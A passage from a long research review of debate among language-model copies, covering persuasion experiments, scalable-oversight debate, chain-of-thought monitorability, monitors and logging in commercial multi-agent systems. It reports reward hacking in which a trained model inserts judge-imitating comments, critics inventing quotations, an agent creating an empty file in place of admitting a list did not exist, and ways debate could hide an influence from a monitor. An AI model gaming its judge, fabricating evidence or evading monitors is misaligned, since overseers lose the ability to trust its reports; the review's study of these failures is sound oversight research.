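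Their answers hardly moved. In each type of committee, members ended the debate with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

Qian does not report option changes separately for each tone, so we can't tell whether members changed options more often on hostile or friendly turns. Any difference is limited, though, because the program assigned the three tones about equally often. Even if every change had happened under one tone, members would have changed options on only about 12–16% of the turns with that tone.

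The overall rate of 4–5% could also be low because a member has no reason to change its option when its partner already agrees. In Qian's counts, members answering a peer that leaned towards disagreement changed their option about 22% of the time when the models came from one family, whether or not they were identical, and about 12% of the time in the mixed committees. Objections therefore had more effect than the overall rate suggests, although most still failed to change the answer.

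### What moved underneath

To test whether a member might keep its answer but become less sure of it, Qian read the option probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling before each turn. After a peer objected, the probability of the option the member already held rose by 3.0 points in Qwen and fell by 1.3 points in Inkling.

A second probe asked the two models to rate their agreement with their own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). As a control, Qian replaced the peer's message with a dull sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated to about the same length. When both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the dull sentence and 5.81 after the real objection. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. So after the objection Qwen agreed less with its earlier wording or reasons but kept its conclusion, an effect that the final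 option alone does not show.

Qian also tested a much stronger instruction, privately ordering one member in each of 300 cases from the mixed committees to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. All these members labelled their replies as disagreement, although 52.3% had strongly agreed at the same point in the original debates. Their partners became more argumentative too, with strong agreement falling from 50.0% to 6.3% of their replies. But the partners changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

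An operator can therefore make the copies of a model visibly disagree without making them reconsider. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a debate by how vigorously the copies argue, because one line in the prompt can make them argue.

The study used only one wording for each tone, and all the questions were in English. Keeping an opinion is also not a fault when the opposing case comes from a model that was told to make it. The results don't show that copies will hold firm on factual questions, where the models that Wynn and colleagues tested often gave up right answers even when promised a payoff for correct ones. Together, the two studies suggest that prompts are an unreliable way to make a copy more or less willing to change its answer.

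### Messages as ordinary outputs

The members of Qian's committees reasoned privately before they replied, and the program passed on only the reply. In this kind of debate, copies read each other's ordinary outputs, not their reasoning traces. When asked to follow the CoT-Control rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded far more often in its outputs than in its reasoning traces, so a model can probably shape what it tells other copies more easily than its private reasoning.

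This is an inference from separate experiments. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues did not run debates, and Qian did not compare messages with traces. The private order to disagree comes closest to a direct test, because it shows that models can reliably write a message that takes an assigned side. The member was also told not to mention its assignment, but Qian measured the stance of each reply, not whether the reply revealed the assignment, so the result provides little evidence about how well models conceal things from each other.

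The inference is weaker where a copy reasons inside the message, as in many of the 2023 debates. A copy that has to calculate the museum's last admission in the text it sends to the others can't easily leave out the rule about first Sundays. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues found that traces were harder to control when the model needed them to reach the right answer, and the same may be true of messages. The inference also matters less for a model like Astra, whose shorter traces are already highly controllable.

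A direct test would give the same copies the same rule twice, once for their messages and once for their private traces, and compare how well they follow it in texts of equal length. The most useful rule would require them to omit something, such as "Do not reveal that another solver's answer influenced yours."

If the inference is right, a copy's messages are weaker evidence of its reasons than its trace is. An operator who stores only the messages keeps a complete record of what the copies read from one another, but discards the text that was harder to shape, at least in older models.

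### Levers that change answers

Operators can assign roles as well as set the tone, and roles can change answers. When Choi and colleagues tried medical roles, most of the gain came from better opening answers, before the copies had exchanged any messages. A role can also make answers worse, so an operator has to test it on the intended task.

So far, requiring models to supply evidence has mostly changed their wording. The format that requires a stated ground for every medical claim helps an auditor find false claims, but it did not make the answers more accurate.

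Zhang and colleagues found that debates between two different models were more accurate than debates between copies of either one. In Qian's committees, mixing models made hostile debates much more openly critical, with members leaning towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies in mixed pairs, compared with 12.0% between copies of one model. Yet members changed their chosen option about equally often. Both results would make sense if different models help by giving the group different opening answers to choose from, rather than by being better at changing one another's minds. If so, an operator could get much of the benefit from a vote across models, without a debate.

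Changes to the program are more predictable than instructions, because they work whether or not the copies follow instructions. Choi and colleagues made copies keep an answer that matched the previous majority, which directly limits what the debate can change. Qian's probability readings suggest that hiding a copy's earlier answer from it might make it reconsider more, though it might also lose more right answers, and Qian did not try it. Before Qwen3.8-27B had taken part in a debate, it gave the option it went on to hold a probability of 45.9%, which rose to 93.0% once its own answer was in the prompt. Batra and colleagues likewise found that models favour text labelled as their own.

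Qian recommends giving the members different information or tools, and one exchange in the study shows why this might work. GPT-5.6 Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation is not something to approve or condemn. Inkling objected that people reading the survey question would take it to be about real relationships, so declining to judge could look evasive. Terra called this persuasive and changed its answer to "morally acceptable". The objection worked because it added a consideration missing from Terra's reasoning, and copies with the same prompt and training can seldom add one.

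In the museum debate, the operator could give one copy the notice and the other the museum's current website, which might list different opening hours. Their disagreement would then provide information about the museum, which no instruction about tone can do. Qian leaves this for future work. A fair test would compare the debate with a single copy that reads both documents, since the extra information might help just as much without a debate.

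## Experiments with judges and monitors

In oversight debate, copies of a model argue to help a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The copies' tendency to keep their own answers is less of a problem here, because only the judge has to be persuaded.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argues that people can train an AI system by rewarding good answers only if they can recognise them, and that some answers will be too complicated for that. It proposes a game in which two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

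A judge can sometimes follow such a dispute without being able to check the whole answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, and Bob disagrees. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a hundred. So Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

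| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. Seven splits are enough for a hundred numbers, and twenty for a million. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob could not have pointed to a half with a false count.

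Irving and colleagues prove a result for an idealised case in which the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters play perfectly. The judge alone can handle only problems it can solve quickly. One adviser lets it also handle problems whose answers it can check quickly, and a debate lets it settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy, since people are not programs and trained models do not play perfectly.

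For ordinary questions, the proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds in the prime-counting game because Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Bob recommends a holiday in Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge still has to know whether that is true. Debate needs some facts that neither side can fake, and Irving and colleagues accept that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that stays hidden. In their one experiment, those facts were the pixels of a handwritten digit, which two agents argued about by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. The classifier's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

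### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories roughly 7,000 tokens long. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, in which a program marked every quotation that came from the story.

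The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

| Help the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much but not all of the hidden information. After a debate, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

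Consultancy is a weak baseline when the single adviser is assigned an answer at random and is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison is useful, but a commercial chatbot does not choose its answers at random. One-sided advice is still a real danger. In the human consultancies that Julian Michael and colleagues ran for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

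*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate again beat the assigned adviser on every type of task. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided guess, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself. An overseer with access to the evidence should therefore read it before setting up a debate.

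On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as maths, logic and science questions, most of debate's advantage disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, judged worse. Much of debate's success with stories may therefore have come from giving the judge quotations it could not otherwise see.

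In a more realistic variant, the adviser chose its own answer and was right on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater had to oppose the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. When the articles were hidden from judges, they were more accurate overall with the single adviser than with debate, because the adviser was usually right. Debate is better for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving wrong answers.

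### Checking an answer in plain view

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

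The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarising what the speakers had written.

| Debater and judge | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
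|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates cover only correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points.

The critic was also clearly better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions in the three pairs that benefited, but not in the other two. Because neither condition held in those two pairs, the five pairs cannot show which condition matters more. Still, adding a critic led two judges to check less, which is a practical warning.

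Most of the benefit came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions. Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. For this purpose, having one fresh copy of the model check the answer once works as well as a debate and uses less compute.

People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the risks of "mirror life". About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each person read only one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single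 adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because people who stopped trusting their first answer and guessed would move from 41.3% to 50% on average. Only the last 7.6 points require the ability to tell which side was right. With about 100 people per experiment, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

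Without planted beliefs, the model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already got most of the answers right, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more room to get worse.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, and judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies that debate sometimes abandon right answers to agree with the majority, and copies that judge evidently do too. For human judges, a simple vote after reading the debate did as well as any discussion.

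### Competing or cooperating advisers

Competition can make a debate less informative. Chen and colleagues, whose theory ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, also tested both on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. They used a score from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to catching every error than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When the two competed, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score fell to 24.9. Debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims that misled the judge.

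When prompted to supply missing evidence and concede good points, the same two models scored 82.1, no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. This cooperative format did better with two models of similar strength. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for the better of the two alone. The competitive format did worse partly because it forced a debate even when both models had agreed at the start. Skipping those debates helped, but the cooperative format still did better.

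*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same preference. A judge with no ability can only choose at random between two opposed answers. If the advisers settle most disagreements between themselves, the outcome depends much less on the judge. The theorem requires advisers whose confidence is reasonably well calibrated, which is a serious restriction for oversight. Irving and colleagues wanted opponents because an overseer may have no grounds to trust either system. Two cooperating copies with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would hear no objection.

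### Whether persuasion favours the truth

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. At each turn, they generated several arguments and kept the one that another model rated as most persuasive. This made debaters on both sides more persuasive, but those defending the right answer gained more, which suggests that winning a debate depends on more than rhetoric. The same method made single advisers more misleading, and judges who relied on them became less accurate.

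In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the same contrast after training the models. Judges were more accurate with models trained to win debates, but not with advisers trained to persuade without an opponent.

The story experiments favoured the truth because the program exposed false quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. On a wider range of tasks, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only slightly, with little effect where the judge could already see everything. The judge's strength also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four oversight games. Elasky and colleagues report that debate succeeded most often at a given gap in strength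 between the judge and the overseen system, but that success in all four games declined as the overseen system became stronger.

The most informative test of persuasion so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini model learned maths from the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, instead of an answer key. Such training is prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

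In the baseline, the model learned to insert comments imitating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. Sustaining that accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the baseline's training.

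Training did not make the critic honest. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating them behaved, after training, just like one prompted to attack. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Adding a rebuttal restored much of the accuracy, although the solver then resorted to capital letters and accusations.

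Debate can therefore improve answers and still produce a transcript full of unreliable statements. A developer who wants a more accurate model may accept that, but it is a bigger problem for someone reading the transcript to learn why the system answered as it did, because the critic was rewarded for how its words affected the judge.

Results on mathematics may also make the method look better than it is, since a judge can check many steps. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which the 2026 paper discusses, found that training by debate raised accuracy but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in the Wells study. They still think players will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

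### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob knows which half is wrong. Beth Barnes described a harder case, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. Bob has good reasons to reject the conclusion but can't find the false step. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

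*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the original proposal as one in which a judge could treat one debater's inability to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it. Under that rule, Alice wins with a false conclusion. Rejecting long arguments is no better, because the judge would also reject true conclusions that need them. Questioning Alice may not help either, because she may not know where the error is.

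In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true without having to identify which one is false. The prover may contest a probability as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that smaller claim.

Suppose the estimator gives each of Alice's 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If errors are independent, the probability that every step is true is

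0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without identifying a specific error. Alice can't easily defeat the estimator, because none of its estimates is far from the truth.

The same example shows the main limitation. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the probability that every step is true rises to about 90%. The outcome depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, and no estimator is likely to be that precise. The guarantee therefore requires stability assumptions, which exclude arguments whose conclusions depend on such small differences. An honest prover whose only argument is long and fragile could still lose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) accordingly describes the result as an analysis of the conditions under which recursive debates remain sound.

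It is still unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Whole transcripts in the story debates were at most 900 words long, which leaves little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. A longer technical argument, such as a safety review of a large program, would be a better test.

### Scoring an answer and finding its cause

In these experiments, the judge has to decide whether an answer is right. A monitor may have a different task, such as finding out what produced the answer. For the museum transcript, the judge has to decide whether last admission is at 15:15, which it can do by reading the notice and ignoring the debate. A monitor might instead have to determine whether A adopted B's answer without checking it, which doesn't require knowing the opening hours.

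Training a model to judge answers does not necessarily help it monitor reasoning. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to assess only the final answer, so a solver that reached the right number was supposed to win even if its reasoning was flawed.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes two inexpensive measures of how well a reasoning trace can be monitored. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. A trace in a secret code could have full coverage but poor legibility, while a trace that clearly states the model's intention to solve the problem and then gives only the answer would be legible but have poor coverage.

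Emmons and colleagues scored reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, using only correct answers to hard problems. They excluded easy problems because the model may not need its trace to solve them, and failed attempts because a trace may be hard to follow when the reasoning itself is muddled. To check the scorer, they damaged good traces. Encoding the text lowered legibility, and deleting steps lowered coverage, as intended. All five models they then scored, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage.

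Neither measure can identify the cause of an answer, because a model could choose its answer for one reason and then write a different, sufficient justification. This matters even more for self-dialogue. B's reply contains all three museum rules, so the full transcript would score highly on coverage even if A and C had copied B blindly. Coverage also doesn't penalise length, so nine replies have more chances than one to include the necessary steps. Low scores are a good warning sign, but a high score for a debate would be little evidence of why the copies gave their answers.

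A more direct approach is to test the monitor itself instead of relying on properties of the trace. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), by Melody Guan and colleagues, as an example.

### Two cases where the evidence came apart

Li and colleagues used two case studies to show that evidence of faithfulness and success at monitoring can occur separately. In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it while the model wrote. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. The step that identified the flaw disappeared in 13 of the 27 cases where it had been present. This is modest evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer. The differences from random directions were close to the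 usual threshold for statistical significance, and they do not show that whole traces were faithful.

Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. They received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their labels matched the human ones in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

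The memory flaw that the jury wrongly accepted shows how this happened. DeepSeek-14B wrote that a null character inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory for a copy. But the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits. Two human reviewers rejected the analysis. More generally, a second expert given the same materials as the jury agreed moderately well with the first expert, so the materials contained enough information for a better verdict.

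Li and colleagues count this as a monitoring failure because they allow a monitor to target any property, including correctness. Under the distinction between judging and finding causes, however, the jury was judging. Its failure shows that an assessment can be unsound even when the relevant reasoning is written out, but not that the jury would have missed a hidden influence.

The second study did include a cause, a note saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without the note. With it, the model chose the endorsed option on 112 questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the note. GPT-5.4, as the monitor, then correctly sorted a set of 22 answers into changed and unchanged.

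The monitor scored 22 out of 22, but it had access to the correct answers, and in this set all 11 changed answers were wrong and all 11 unchanged ones were right. A rule that looked only at the final answer would have scored the same. Li and colleagues point this out, yet their sample reporting statement still lists the monitor's success as supported against the baseline. The result supports using the monitor on similar cases, but not the claim that reading the trace helped.

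The study also lacked evidence about whether the traces were faithful. Of the selected traces, 73% mentioned the expert, and these mentions may have described the influence accurately. However, seven attempts to locate the influence at a particular site in the network failed, perhaps because it was spread too widely or because the methods were too weak.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives the same monitor matched transcripts from a single reasoning trace and from self-dialogue, so there is no direct evidence on whether self-dialogue makes the cause of an answer easier or harder to detect.

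A suitable experiment would start with a cause researchers control, such as an expert's endorsement of one option. The model would answer each question in a single trace, by independent reflection and by debate, using about the same number of tokens each time. In the conditions with several copies, only one copy would see the endorsement. Repeating each run many times without the endorsement would show how much it changed the answers. Some endorsements should favour the right option, so that the monitor can't infer the cause from a wrong answer alone.

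Accuracy would be a misleading score for the monitor. Suppose the endorsement changes 40 of 100 answers from single traces but only 20 of 100 from debates. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 60% of the time on single traces and 80% on debates, while detecting none of the changes. A better score is the share of changed answers that the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, compared with the share caught by a monitor that sees only the final answer.

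The researchers should also vary what the monitor reads: the closing explanation, all the messages between copies, or the messages plus each copy's private trace. Debate could hide the expert's influence if the copy that saw the endorsement gives a plausible argument for the endorsed option and never mentions the expert. The other copies, which did not see the endorsement, could then repeat the argument, and their traces would contain no sign of the endorsement. But debate could also help the monitor, because the record would show the other two copies changing their answers immediately after reading the first copy's message.

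If the monitor identifies more causes from debates than from single traces, but no more than from independent reflection, the extra answers are enough to explain the improvement. If debate does better than reflection only when the monitor is given every message, operators would have a strong reason to keep the full transcript.

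## Systems in use: what users, operators and developers can observe

Researchers who run debates as experiments keep every message, but users of commercial systems often see only the final answer, and the firms that deploy those systems may see little more.

Commercial products in which AI agents discuss a question before answering it are still uncommon. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups how they use agents, meaning language models that repeatedly plan a step, act through a tool such as web search, and read the result. They found that few organisations deliberately build systems in which agents work together. Coding tools do split a job among several agents, and some customer-service systems pass a request from one agent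 to the next, but often only one agent is active at a time.

### Four or sixteen agents behind one answer

One such product is Grok 4.20 multi-agent, a test version from the AI company xAI. According to xAI's documentation page *Multi Agent*, as of June 2026, customers choose either 4 or 16 agents. The agents discuss the request and can search the web and the social network X. A leader agent combines their findings and writes the answer. The page lists one model name for the whole team, which suggests that the agents are copies of one model but doesn't confirm it.

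Operators reach the system through a programming interface, and their own software decides how much of the response to pass on to users.

| Material | What the operator receives by default | What the operator receives with the encrypted-content setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's tool calls and final answer | Readable text | Readable text |
| Other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs | Nothing | Encrypted text |
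| Tokens and tool calls billed | Usage figures | Usage figures |

The encrypted text lets a later request continue from the earlier discussion. The documentation describes no way to decrypt it, so an operator can store it and send it back but can't use it to audit the answer. The operator pays for the hidden agents' tokens and searches, so they can tell roughly how much work the agents did, but not what they wrote.

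xAI is in a different position. Its servers run the agents and pass text between them, so xAI must have that text in readable form at least while the discussion lasts. The documentation doesn't mention whether the company keeps it afterwards or whether anyone reviews it. Hiding a discussion from customers does not necessarily hide it from the developer, but customers have no means of checking what the developer does with it.

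If this system answered the museum question, the user would see "15:15" and the leader's explanation. The user could check the explanation against the notice or, for a research question, open the cited sources. These checks test accuracy and groundedness, but the user would not learn from them that two of the agents had started with 16:15, or which message changed their answers.

Operators also have limited control over the discussion. They can choose the number of agents, turn the built-in tools on or off, and word the request carefully. The documentation describes no setting for the number of rounds, the agents' roles or how the leader resolves disagreements. Operators also can't set the usual limit on response length.

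xAI recommends 16 agents for complex research but publishes no accuracy figures on the page, either for 16 agents against 4 or for a team against one agent. Any claim by the company that the team hallucinates less, meaning that it invents fewer facts, would need a comparison with a single Grok agent that had the same search tools and a similar number of tokens. Without one, the searches might deserve the credit. Microsoft's diagnostic panel is a useful precedent, because its underlying model was almost as accurate without the panel.

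### Failures in systems with open records

Outside researchers can learn more from systems that release their records. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. A trace here is the record of a whole run, including the messages between agents, rather than one model's reasoning. The researchers had to exclude closed commercial systems because they could not get the traces.

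They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The first group covers problems with how the system is set up, such as agents that ignore the task, ignore their assigned role or repeat finished steps. The second covers coordination problems, such as one agent withholding information that another needs. The third covers agents verifying a result badly or not at all. Reid and colleagues put coordination failures at roughly a third of the total.

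One of the coordination failures, a mismatch between an agent's stated reasoning and its action, made up 13.2% of all failures. The percentages for the 14 failure types add up to 100, so this figure is a share of failures and does not give the proportion of runs or messages in which agents contradicted themselves.

It also doesn't measure how often the reasoning was unfaithful. A mismatch is a contradiction that a reader can see. For example, a museum copy might write that the museum closes early on first Sundays and then submit 16:15 anyway. A reader finds no mismatch when a copy's stated reason fits its answer but did not produce it. An observational study can't detect such cases, because nobody intervenes to test what the answer depends on.

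Cemri and colleagues list one language model for each configuration, so the agents within a system were apparently copies of one model with different instructions. This makes the study relevant to self-dialogue. But many of these agents split a job, such as writing and testing software, instead of debating a single answer. The percentages also cannot show whether one copy working alone would have contradicted itself less often.

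The comparison is also limited because the agents in Cemri's sample worked under a shared coordinating program and in a shared workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. When each agent has its own private context, some of the 14 failures, such as losing the conversation history, no longer arise in the same form. The paper's own list of failures includes acting on another agent's corroboration without checking it, which it maps to Cemri's "incomplete verification" type. This failure is very close to the worry about A and B, and counting it separately would be more useful for judging debates than counting the broader type.

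In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures produced no error message. The paper describes these responses as plausible but unusable, and people found the problems only by inspecting the output. Three other language models used the final response and the correct answer to try to identify what had gone wrong, but they disagreed about the details. Someone who sees only a Grok leader's answer to a real question would have even less information, because they wouldn't have the correct answer.

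### Why no single log contains the decision

Even an operator who keeps every log may struggle to reconstruct a decision. Reid and colleagues explain that planning and deliberation are spread over several agents' contexts, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. In a team of 16, one agent might find a document, a second might misread the first agent's summary of it, and the leader might repeat the error. The leader's log would then contain the false claim but not the document that contradicts it.

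They distinguish three obstacles to finding the cause of an outcome. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but so long that the decisive step is hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the outcome arose from many reasonable actions together. The final vote in the museum debate is a simple example of the third obstacle. All three copies voted for 15:15, so removing any one vote would leave the answer unchanged.

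Agents can influence each other through shared files as well as messages. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no such list. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. These were different models, so shared weights can't explain the whole episode. A log of the chat alone would also have left out the empty file, which was much of the reason the agents believed the list existed.

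The framework suggests several practices that would make such decisions easier to trace. Applied to the museum system, they would work as follows.

| Practice | What it would add to the museum record |
|---|---|
| Log the full chain of actions, messages and relevant context | All nine replies in order, the prompt behind each one, and the final count |
| Give every running copy its own identity | Proof that A changed its answer in round 1 and C did not, although both run the same model |
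| Log what each agent inferred from a message | A's statement of what it took B's reply to mean |
| Pass messages in a fixed, readable format | Separate fields for the sender, the answer and the rule behind it |
| Ask reviewers to reconstruct past decisions | A measure of how often they can work out why C switched |

The first two practices are the most useful for finding causes. With A's exact prompt, the model version and the settings, an auditor can remove B's reply, run A again several times and see whether it still moves to 15:15. Without the prompt, the auditor has to rely on A's explanation. Logging what A inferred is less dependable, because if A writes the entry itself, the entry, like its explanation, may not reflect what influenced A's decision.

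A fixed format can prevent some failures. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant sends a booking agent a plain sentence that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with an empty field for the airport would have prompted a question. The choice of fields matters in a debate, though, because a form with room for an answer and a confidence score, but not for an objection, would have dropped B's remark about first Sundays.

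Some of the framework's other suggestions could make records worse if operators apply them carelessly. It proposes shortening or summarising the discussion agents read, to stop them from drifting into a false consensus. It also proposes paraphrasing messages before they reach the next agent, to block hidden codes. Both measures change what the agents see, so operators need to log the original text as well as the version the program passed on.

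Reid and colleagues offer these practices as options and do not test whether they help anyone find out why a group of copies chose an answer. Their proposal to have reviewers reconstruct completed cases would be a good way to start. xAI could carry out all of these practices, but an operator of Grok's multi-agent system could carry out few of them, since the messages arrive encrypted or not at all.

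### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

A complete log is useful only if its text remains informative, and training can make it less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

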